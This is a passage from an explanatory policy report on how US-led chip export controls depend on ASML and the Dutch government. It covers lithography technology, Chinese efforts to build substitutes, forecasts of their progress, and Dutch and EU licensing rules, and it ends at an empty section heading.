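# How Western chip controls depend on the Netherlands and ASML, and whether they would survive pressure

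## ASML's machines and the American effort to deny China advanced chips

Advanced chips do most of the calculating behind modern artificial intelligence. Since 2019 the United States has tried to keep China from obtaining the best ones and the machines that make them. Much of that effort depends on the Netherlands. ASML, a company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, builds machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, and nobody else sells the most advanced kind. ASML needs an export licence from the Dutch government to ship its more capable machines to China.

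Some people conclude from this that the policy is fragile. If Chinese pressure, a trade dispute or a crisis led the Dutch government to relax its controls, the policy might fail even if the United States held firm. Assessing that argument requires knowing something about the machines, because they differ greatly in what they can print and governments control them differently.

### How lithography prints a chip

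A chip is a stack of patterned layers built on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Lithography prints the pattern of each layer with light. ASML describes its machines as essentially projectors. Light passes through a mask, a blueprint four times larger than the pattern wanted on the chip. The optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, until copies cover the wafer. This process is repeated 100 times or more to make a whole chip, with each pattern printed on top of the last.

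Other machines do the work between prints, such as etching the pattern into the material below and depositing the material for the next layer. Graphien, a pseudonymous chip-industry veteran, notes in the 2023 essay *Litho World & Commerce* that the photoresist image is temporary, so if a factory measures the image and finds it out of place, it can strip the coating off and print again. Reprinting takes up machine time, so factories do it sparingly.

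### EUV, immersion DUV and dry DUV

The machines differ mainly in the light they use. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use lasers with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, more than 14 times shorter, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Wavelength matters because of an equation from nineteenth-century optics, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as:

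CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. k1 covers everything else about the process and cannot physically go below 0.25.

A dry DUV machine has only air between the lens and the wafer, which keeps the numerical aperture below 1. Immersion DUV machines, which ASML developed in 2003, have a layer of water there instead. The water raises the aperture to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With 193 nm light, the equation then gives a lower limit of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. Real machines come close to this limit. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a resolution of 38 nm and a speed of 330 wafers an hour for that machine, a current immersion model. EUV machines have a smaller aperture than immersion machines, but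 their much shorter wavelength still lets them print finer features. The figures below come from ASML's *EUV lithography systems* and *DUV lithography systems*, and from the pages already named.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Finest feature in one pass | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry DUV | 248 or 193 nm | below 1 | 65 nm on one current 193 nm model | coarser layers |
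| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | up to 1.35 | 38 nm | middle layers of advanced chips, and the finest layers where a factory has no EUV |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm | finest layers of the 7, 5 and 3 nm generations |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm | finest layers from the 2 nm generation on |

EUV light is very hard to make and to handle. Inside the machine, a generator fires droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that gives off the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Most materials, including the glass in lenses, absorb EUV, so the machine steers the light with mirrors in a vacuum. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing the technology. According to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), one machine costs $250 million and is the size of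 a bus.

Even in a leading-edge chip, EUV machines print only the most intricate layers, and older DUV machines print the rest. A factory that cannot buy EUV can therefore make most of an advanced chip in the usual way, but it will struggle to print the few finest layers.

### Multi-patterning

Chipmakers name each generation of chips, or node, after a length, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm, but these names are labels more than measurements. In a typical 7 nm process, the tightest wires repeat every 40 nm, according to a 2023 article on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site. An immersion machine that prints 38 nm lines with 38 nm gaps makes a pattern that repeats every 76 nm, nearly twice the spacing needed. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* puts the comfortable limit of immersion DUV at the 28 nm node.

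Multi-patterning gets around this by printing one layer in several passes. In the simplest version, the factory prints every other line and etches it, then coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Two passes at 76 nm give a pattern that repeats every 38 nm, just fine enough for the 40 nm wires. Another version doubles the lines with a single print. The factory grows a thin film on the sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two thin walls in its place. Repeating the film and removal steps gives four walls for each printed line. At these sizes, though, the machine can only print plain stripes, and cutting them into useful wires takes further exposures.

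A layer that needs four exposures takes four times the machine time. Each exposure must also line up with the one before, with an error (the "overlay") of a few nanometres at most. Graphien explains that factories normally let a wafer go through any of a set of matched machines, which nearly doubles the overlay error compared with keeping it on one machine. To reduce the error, a chipmaker can use a single machine for the critical layers, measure more often or reprint more often, but all of these use up capacity. If a factory reprints 30% of its wafers, it needs 30% more machines to keep output level. Each additional step can also ruin chips, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work). For example, if each additional exposure spoiled 2% of the chips, about 82% would survive ten such exposures and 55% would survive thirty.

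Chipmakers can still produce 7 nm chips without EUV. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, notes in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the American company Intel both did so. Graphien puts the number of passes at three or four for a handful of critical layers. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made a 7 nm chip this way for a Huawei phone, to some surprise in Washington. TechInsights expected the method could take SMIC to 5 nm and perhaps 3 nm, but with lower yields and higher costs. In *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found Chinese firms approaching the 5 nm class, with larger chips, lower yields and longer production times.

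The size of the cost penalty is debatable. The SemiWiki article claims that double patterning with DUV is much cheaper per layer than a single EUV exposure and uses half the energy. But that comparison does not show how many working chips a factory gets from each machine, which matters more for a country that cannot freely buy more machines.

### ASML and its Chinese customers

ASML has made lithography machines since 1984. It also sells software for designing masks, and equipment for measuring and inspecting the results, according to ASML's *Our products*. It earns a great deal from servicing machines it has already delivered, which includes maintenance, spare parts, software updates and calibration. The machines are so delicate that this work is almost continuous. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ChinaTalk's analysis of a bill now before the US Congress, describes full-time ASML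 staff stationed at customers' factories.

ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from the €9.3 billion that ASML (2026) reported for the previous quarter. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a net income of €4.96 billion and a forecast of €44 billion to €45 billion in full-year sales. Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter, about 28% of sales. The Austrian magazine trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) calls ASML the most valuable listed company in Europe. Demand for AI chips is the main reason for the boom, and ASML expects its planned output to fall short of what customers want in both 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026).

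China is a big market for the older machines in particular. It took most of the immersion systems that ASML sold in 2024, according to House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by a committee of the US Congress. Five Chinese companies come up again and again in the debate over controls:

- SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's leading contract chipmaker, which means that it manufactures chips other companies design.
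- Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group, designs phone processors and the Ascend line of AI chips, and relies on SMIC to manufacture for it.
- CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and AI systems.
- YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off.
- Hua Hong is a contract chipmaker that works mostly on older generations of chips.

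Chipmakers do not all need the same machines. Flash memory improves by stacking more layers rather than by shrinking features, so Graphien expects that flash makers will never need EUV. The lack of EUV hurts processors most. The best chip made in China at the end of 2025 was Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, manufactured by SMIC. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the chip performed like a leading Android phone chip from three years earlier.

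### The denial strategy

The denial strategy is the American policy of keeping China from buying the most advanced chips or making them in quantity. AI is now the main reason for it, though military uses of computing in general were a concern from the start. Training a large AI model and running it for millions of users take an enormous number of simple calculations, which specialised chips called accelerators carry out in parallel. With smaller transistors, a designer can fit more on a chip and use less electricity per calculation. A developer with older chips can partly compensate by using more of them, but this takes more wafers, more power and more equipment to link the chips. A country whose factories already make too few good chips has trouble supplying the extra ones.

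In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to the companies named on it. The same year, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, as IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to China's whole chip industry. It set the thresholds at processors of 14 nm or finer, DRAM of 18 nm or finer and flash memory of 128 layers or more.

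These rules cover both finished chips and the tools for making them. If the United States blocked only the chips, Chinese firms could buy the machines and make their own, and if it blocked only the machines, they could keep importing accelerators from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market. A ban on chip sales works quickly, but chips are small and easy to smuggle. Controls on tools work more slowly, since a factory keeps the machines it already has. They are harder to evade, though, because a lithography machine can weigh 180 tons and needs parts and expert servicing after delivery.

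Controls on chipmaking tools have also become more important because American policy on finished chips has wavered. Officials in Washington have disputed whether Nvidia could sell China its H20 and later its H200 accelerators, and IO+ reports that the US government let Nvidia go on selling advanced chips there in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The more finished chips reach China, the less the limits on its own chipmaking matter in the short run, but supporters of denial see those limits as the lasting part of the policy. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill that presses allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment or face American rules, calls for aligned controls "to prevent gaps".

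SMIC's 7 nm phone chip did not by itself defeat the policy, because the American case for blocking EUV had been that China could not make such chips in quantity without it. Supporters of controls think the policy has achieved a good deal. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, holds that equipment controls have significantly set back China's AI chips. Fedasiuk and Torres agree that controls slowed China down but warn that older machines are now helping it narrow the gap.

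### The argument that the strategy is fragile

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Denial depends on machines that only ASML makes.
2. The Netherlands decides whether ASML may sell them.
3. The Netherlands can be pressed into loosening its controls.
4. Loosening would give China enough additional chips to defeat the policy.

If all four premises are true, the strategy has a single point of failure that the United States does not control. The argument needs every premise, so someone who is 80% sure of each one, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of all four together. Even if a premise is false, the strategy could still fail for reasons unrelated to the Dutch, for instance if the United States decided to sell China the chips itself.

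The premise about machines treats ASML as a chokepoint, meaning the source of a product that an industry needs, that few suppliers make, that cannot soon be replaced and that a government can withhold. ChinaTalk's analysis supports this, rating Chinese tools for etching and depositing material, but not Chinese lithography, as at or near the level that advanced chips require. China is trying to improve its lithography, and *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei as a central organiser. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) cites reports that a Chinese immersion machine has entered mass production.

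The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's machines, but the United States also claims authority over some foreign-made machines that contain American technology. To say that Western chip controls depend on the Netherlands is therefore to claim that the Dutch government has the final say in practice as well as on paper.

One form of pressure is economic coercion, which means threatening or imposing economic harm to make a government change its policy. China has some means of doing this because it buys from ASML and supplies raw materials that European industry needs. A war or a financial crisis could also change Dutch priorities without anyone making a threat. In 2026, however, the loudest pressure on the Dutch government has come from Washington, which wants tighter controls. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the foreign trade minister,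 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act. China might therefore push the Dutch into loosening controls, or American demands might wear out Dutch willingness to cooperate.

The last premise depends on how much the Dutch loosen their controls and how many more chips China could make as a result. Loosening here means any change in Dutch rules, licensing, servicing or enforcement that gives Chinese chipmakers more than they had. An EUV sale would count, and so would a licence for one more immersion model or laxer checks on spare parts, though their effects on Chinese output would be very different. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that China's existing fleet of several hundred DUV machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of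 high-end processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon that go into a chip package) in 2026. If that estimate is right, a Dutch concession would add to a supply that is already large, and some of the harm expected from future loosening has already happened under the current controls.

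## How far the denial effort depends on ASML

The fragility argument assumes that denial depends on machines that only ASML makes. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and very nearly the only maker of immersion DUV machines, but much of the other equipment in a chip factory comes from other companies. Chinese firms are also trying to build their own lithography machines. How soon they succeed matters a great deal, because a Dutch concession helps China most while it has no good machines of its own.

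### What makes a chokepoint

A product is a chokepoint when buyers need it, few suppliers make it, replacing it would be slow, and a government can withhold it. Much of the theory behind the term comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who argue in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) that global business tends to run through a few hubs because this is efficient, and that governments can later use the hubs to coerce each other. One of their main examples is SWIFT, a messaging service based near Brussels that about 11,000 financial institutions use to send payment instructions. A bank that loses access has great trouble moving money abroad, so a government that can order SWIFT to drop a bank has power over that bank.

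Farrell and Newman point out that a state with a hub on its territory has this power only if it also has laws and agencies that can direct the hub. For example, the United States has used its central place in the internet for surveillance, but it lacks the legal means to make American internet firms cut other countries off. If several states host the hubs, they have to act together. In a market with many suppliers, such as oil, no state has a single point of control.

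A monopoly is not a chokepoint if customers can do without the product or the monopolist's government has no power to stop exports. Two or three competing firms can also form a chokepoint if their governments cooperate. A chokepoint also differs from a production bottleneck, which is whatever step limits output at the moment. The expected shortage of ASML's machines, for example, is a bottleneck for chipmakers everywhere, but ASML can relieve it by expanding.

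ASML fits the theory imperfectly. SWIFT is hard to leave because a rival would have to win over thousands of banks at about the same time, but ASML's position depends mostly on how hard its machines are to build. A Chinese rival would need a machine that works well enough and a handful of Chinese chipmakers to buy it, which the Chinese government could press them to do. China could therefore stop depending on ASML fairly quickly once a good substitute exists.

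### Comparing the tools

The table applies the four conditions to the main types of equipment as of late 2026.

| Tool | Needed for advanced chips? | Main suppliers outside China | Best Chinese substitute | Withheld from China? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV | Yes, to make the finest layers at a competitive cost | ASML | A prototype that has made no working chips | Yes, since 2019 |
| Immersion DUV | Yes | ASML, with Nikon far behind | A first few machines, which need more testing | Partly |
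| Dry DUV | Yes, for coarser layers | ASML, Nikon and Canon | Some machines, with few sales so far | Mostly not |
| Etching and deposition | Yes | Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron | Tools at or near the level required | Partly, mainly for advanced factories |

EUV is the clearest chokepoint. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML has 5,100 suppliers. ASML also limits rivals' access to its most important suppliers. It bought Cymer, which makes the light source, in 2013. It owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics, and that subsidiary works only for ASML. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV, but neither commercialized it.

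Need is the most debatable condition for EUV, since factories can make 7 nm chips without it by multi-patterning. Huawei is also trying to get better chips out of older machines through a design method called logic folding. According to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026), the method abandons the usual flat layout to shorten the wires. Signals then travel less far, so the chip can run faster without smaller transistors. But Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, described EUV as essential for advanced chips and acknowledged that China relies on DUV for now.

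ASML had 98.7% of the immersion DUV market in 2024 and Nikon had the other 1.3%, according to data that AI Futures Project cites. But SMIC uses Nikon's NSR-S631E alongside ASML's machines on its 7 nm lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, and Nikon might sell more if Chinese buyers could no longer buy from ASML. Withholding immersion machines therefore takes Japanese cooperation as well as Dutch.

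The denial effort also depends on a decision to withhold ASML's machines, which the Netherlands has only partly made. Van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, notes that existing rules curb only some of ASML's immersion exports. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 and can still get one capable immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, under licence. The Dutch government could therefore make fuller use of immersion DUV as a chokepoint.

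Dry DUV is a weaker case, because three foreign firms make the machines and China can buy most of them. China's own industry is not strong here. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's oldest lithography firm, does best in i-line machines, which use longer-wavelength light than DUV and print older kinds of chips. Even in i-line machines, SMEE has only 4% of the world market.

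China seems better able to replace foreign etching and deposition tools than ASML's lithography machines. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese toolmakers have the technical ability, but their tools might process fewer wafers an hour, and they would struggle to replace all the Japanese tools in Chinese factories quickly. According to TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026), Chinese gains in equipment for older generations of chips are already reducing the revenue of Western and Japanese toolmakers, while Chinese lithography poses little threat to ASML. Some specialised tools remain hard to replace, such as those for cryogenic etching, which cuts into very cold wafers. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron dominate that field.

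The denial effort therefore depends on ASML more than on any other supplier, but others matter too. A Chinese factory with a good lithography machine would still need photoresist. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the photoresist used in immersion machines, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Japan supplies much of the rest.

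### China's own lithography machines

China's efforts go back to 2002, when SMEE started work on a dry 193 nm machine as part of a state research programme. It fell well short, and Beijing began another programme in 2008. SMEE had a 193 nm prototype by 2011 but could not turn it into a commercial product. A simpler 248 nm machine earned about $50 million before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. Most of the machines SMEE sold were used for packaging, the stage after the chip is finished, where the patterns are much coarser.

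China's effort to build its own chipmaking tools sped up after Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020. The toolmaker SiCarrier spun out of Huawei the next year, and its affiliate Yuliangsheng began work on immersion lithography. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng machine intended for the 28 nm node.

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. It planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders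 and no website, and it has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Reuters relied on one unnamed source for this, who also said that the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's.

Tom's Hardware calculates that five machines is less than 4% of the roughly 130 immersion systems ASML delivers in a typical year. Twenty would be about 15%. But China imported an average of only 45 DUV machines a year between 2021 and 2024, so 20 domestic ones would add significantly to its supply if they worked as well.

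The main unknown is how well the Chinese machine performs. It reportedly prints features for the 28 nm node in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. But nobody has published its speed or its overlay, which is 2.5 nm on ASML's best immersion machines. If it ran at half the speed of ASML's, twenty machines would do the work of ten from ASML. Poor overlay would further reduce the number of good chips, especially on layers that need three or four exposures. JP Morgan's analysts similarly argued that a factory needs good yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, and that making a handful of machines doesn't prove they can deliver any of these.

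SMEE showed new machines in November 2026. According to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), the company claims that Chinese firms supply more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines, and that these machines are moving into volume production. The 90% figure is hard to interpret because a machine with even one foreign part that nobody in China can make is still open to export controls, and the remaining parts are likely to be the difficult ones. SMEE has also made announcements before that did not lead to many sales, so orders from chipmakers would be better evidence.

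China's work on EUV is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project, with Huawei heavily involved, had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not made working chips. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries. Former ASML employees helped, and around 100 recent graduates worked on taking components apart and copying them. AI Futures Project compares the prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, more than a decade before chipmakers used EUV commercially.

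A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled its own EUV light source in October 2026. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. A dim source takes longer to expose each wafer, so the same expensive machine makes fewer chips. The source must also run steadily for long periods, and Li identifies power and stability as major unsolved problems. Even with a good light source, China would still need the mirrors, moving stages and software, and would have to make them all work together.

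### When China could replace ASML

Published forecasts range widely, partly because forecasters mean different things by success.

| Date | Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| June 2026 | AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production between 2032 and 2038 | Large-scale 5 nm production between 2037 and 2044 |
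| September 2026 | UBS | High-volume manufacturing in two to five years | No viable machine within a decade |
| October 2026 | Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst | Chinese lithography in general increasingly competitive between 2028 and 2030 | No separate forecast |

AI Futures Project bases its dates on ASML's history. It assumes that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was roughly where ASML was in 2007. ASML took eight more years to produce the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, and TSMC began making 7 nm chips commercially three years after that. Adding eight or eleven years to 2025 gives 2033 or 2036. A second method starts from when each industry began work on DUV and gives 2032 to 2038. For EUV, the first method gives 2037 to 2039 and the second gives 2038 to 2044.

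The Swiss bank UBS used patents instead. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, the bank's analysts judged Chinese patents for light sources and lasers comparable to ASML's position in 2004, 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. If China took the same 15 years from 2026, it would mass-produce them in 2041, which is within the AI Futures range.

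The two forecasts for immersion DUV concern different milestones, which may explain why they seem to disagree. A Chinese firm could meet UBS's forecast of high-volume manufacturing by making many machines suitable for 28 nm chips, but that would not meet AI Futures' milestone, which is Chinese chipmakers using such machines to produce 7 nm chips at scale. The gap between these stages was long for ASML, which shipped a machine good enough for 22 nm in 2009, nine years before TSMC's 7 nm production.

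Using one company's history to predict another's is risky. China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as its early attempt to make EUV light from xenon rather than tin. It can hire people who have done the work before, steal designs and take apart machines it already owns. AI may speed up the software and simulation. But ASML developed EUV with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, the world's best chipmakers, and with suppliers who already led their fields. Chinese toolmakers have less experienced partners, and export controls on other tools make it harder to test a new machine on advanced chips.

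The news from Aishengna came after the AI Futures forecast and is a reason to lean towards the forecast's earlier dates. Yuliangsheng had been aiming for mass production in 2027, and its successor seems to have started a year early. But the forecast's dates depend mainly on how many years it takes to improve the first machine, and the July reports contain little evidence about that.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

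ASML argues that tighter controls would defeat their own purpose. In October 2026 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that passing the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China, but there is still a good case for the claim.

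The main argument is that cutting off ASML's machines would give Chinese toolmakers customers. A new lithography machine improves when a chipmaker runs real wafers through it and tells the maker what went wrong. While Chinese chipmakers can buy from ASML, they have little reason to accept the lower yields and slower output of a Chinese machine. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use a Chinese-made one in its factory. Without ASML's machines, chipmakers would have to work with domestic suppliers, who would then get the feedback and income they lacked. Something similar has already happened in etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers' sales rose sharply after foreign controls.

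Farrell and Newman expected this kind of response. They noted in 2019 that an American decision to cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE out of global supply chains seemed to have made Beijing reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. They argue that a country stays with a foreign hub only while the drawbacks of staying are smaller than those of leaving.

Supporters of controls reply that Beijing had already decided to develop its own lithography. The lithography programmes of 2002 and 2008 and the Made in China 2025 plan, which made domestic EUV a goal in 2015, all came before the first blocked EUV sale in 2019. China's main state chip fund is looking to invest $48 billion in its current phase, with lithography as an explicit target. If China is already trying as hard as it can, more controls cannot make it try much harder. ChinaTalk's analyst also considers the objection weak.

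Both sides are partly right. Beijing's commitment predates the controls, but SMEE had almost two decades of state support and still found few customers. After 2020, Huawei and SMIC began to need domestic equipment for their own business. The controls therefore probably sped up China's progress in lithography, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

Even if controls speed up China's own production of machines, that would not show that they are counterproductive, because they also deny China machines in the meantime. Suppose a full ban on DUV sales started in 2027 and brought large-scale Chinese production forward from 2035 to 2033. If China would otherwise have imported 45 machines a year, it would have 360 fewer imported machines by the end of 2034. To make up for this, Chinese firms would have to build 180 a year in 2033 and 2034, which is more than ASML's usual annual output of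 immersion machines. If the ban brought production forward by four years, they would need to build 90 a year. So the objection is strong only if controls bring Chinese production forward by many years, or if China can expand production very fast.

By the same reasoning, a Dutch decision to sell more machines would help Chinese chipmakers immediately but take customers away from Aishengna and SMEE, which complicates the fragility argument. Beijing could limit that loss by ordering chipmakers to keep buying Chinese machines, and Chinese engineers would have more ASML machines to study. The sales could therefore help or hurt Chinese lithography overall.

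### Whether other controls would still hold

Another objection to the premise is that China would face other barriers even if it could buy anything it wanted from ASML. The United States restricts sales of finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and many other chipmaking tools. Huawei also cannot simply have TSMC manufacture its best designs. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes TSMC as a chokepoint in its own right at the stage where factories turn wafers into chips.

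Memory is an especially serious constraint for AI. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM chips placed close to the processor to supply it with data very quickly. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* explains that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are held in this memory while the model runs. An accelerator with too little of it spends much of its time waiting for data. If China could print twice as many processors but could not get more memory for them, its usable computing power would not double.

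But these barriers depend on ASML more than they seem to. Controls on finished chips don't limit what China makes at home. Controls on memory work only until CXMT can make enough good memory itself, and because CXMT prints its DRAM with lithography machines, more machines from ASML would weaken these controls over time. Controls on etching, deposition and measuring equipment depend less on ASML, since American and Japanese firms make most of the foreign tools. These controls would help most where Chinese tools are still behind, but Chinese firms are catching up faster in this equipment than in lithography.

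The other barriers would delay SMIC most if ASML sold it EUV machines. ASML began shipping one EUV model in 2017, but even with its full support, TSMC and Samsung did not use that model commercially until 2019, and 5 nm production followed in 2020. SMIC would have less experience and worse access to other tools, so it would probably take longer. More immersion machines would involve less delay, because SMIC already uses them on its 7 nm lines.

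## Who decides what ASML may sell and repair

Governments other than the Netherlands may be able to stop ASML from selling its machines to China, although the fragility argument assumes that the decision is Dutch. Formal control is the power to grant or refuse the export licence, while effective control is the power to stop a sale in practice, for example by withholding a part that the machine needs.

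Several governments can have effective control over ASML's sales at once, since any one of them can block a sale that the others allow. A Dutch refusal stops ASML from shipping a machine. But Dutch policy would be the weak point only if Dutch approval were also enough for the machine to ship over a US objection.

### How the Dutch licence works

Dutch export controls start from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation because it covers goods with both civilian and military uses. It applies in every member state, and its Annex I lists goods that need a licence to leave the EU. The European Commission can amend the annex, but national governments license individual shipments.

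Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state require licences for goods that are not in Annex I, on grounds of public security or human rights. The government must inform the Commission and the other member states but does not need their approval.

The Netherlands used this power in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), a regulation on advanced chipmaking equipment. Exporting the listed machines from the Netherlands requires a licence from the foreign trade minister. The exporter applies to Customs and names the destination, recipient and end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement about what the customer will do with the machine. Companies can also file a trial application, using a form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can withdraw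 it if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions, or if foreign or security policy requires it. The ministry expected only 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

The cabinet decides on each licence application individually, as the Dutch IT magazine Computable reported, and the regulation contains no formula for those decisions. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes this as still the government's preferred approach in November 2026. According to the regulation's explanatory note, the government wants to check the end user and the end use in advance because advanced chips can go into weapons. The note also refers to the long-term security interests of the Netherlands and its allies, which is broad enough to justify a refusal in almost any case involving advanced machines, but it does not oblige the minister to refuse.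 The regulation applies to every destination outside the EU and does not mention China. Dutch policy towards China could therefore change a great deal without any change in the law.

The list covers lithography machines that can print features of 45 nm or less, as calculated by the Rayleigh formula with a k1 of 0.25. With 193 nm light, this requires a numerical aperture of at least 0.25 × 193 / 45, or about 1.07. Dry machines have numerical apertures below 1, so the list covers immersion machines but not dry ones.

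Immersion machines also differ in overlay, which the Dutch rules measure with the same machine printing both layers. The 2023 regulation covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. In September 2024, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the licence requirement to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nm, which included older machines such as the NXT:1980Di. The EU then added many of the goods on Dutch national lists to Annex I, and the ministry's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) shortened the Dutch list to match.

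| Machine | List it is on | Who could take it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV | EU | European Commission |
| Immersion DUV, overlay of 1.50 nm or less | EU, since November 2025 | European Commission |
| Immersion DUV, overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | Netherlands | Dutch government |
| Immersion DUV with a larger overlay, and dry DUV | Neither | |

The Dutch government still decides on licences for everything in the first three rows. But it can no longer drop the licence requirement for the best immersion machines by itself, as it could before November 2025. It could still drop the requirement for the older ones by issuing a new ministerial regulation.

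The Dutch list also covers specially designed parts, and the software and technology needed to use the older immersion machines. Under EU export law, "use" includes maintenance and repair. One entry covers equipment that raises a controlled immersion machine's output by 1% or more. In January 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) gave the rules a second legal basis in the Dutch Strategic Services Act, which covers services connected with sensitive goods.

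The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) notes that shipments from the Netherlands to other EU countries do not need this licence, so a machine could in principle avoid the Dutch control by leaving the EU from another member state. Article 10 of the Dual-Use Regulation addresses this. Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force* explains that an exporter in another member state also needs a licence for goods on the Dutch list, but only if that state's authorities have warned that the goods may serve uses that threaten public security or human rights. Article 10 could not work until the Commission published the national lists together, which it first did on 20 October 2023, according to the University of Liège (2023).

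### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement no longer settles the matter

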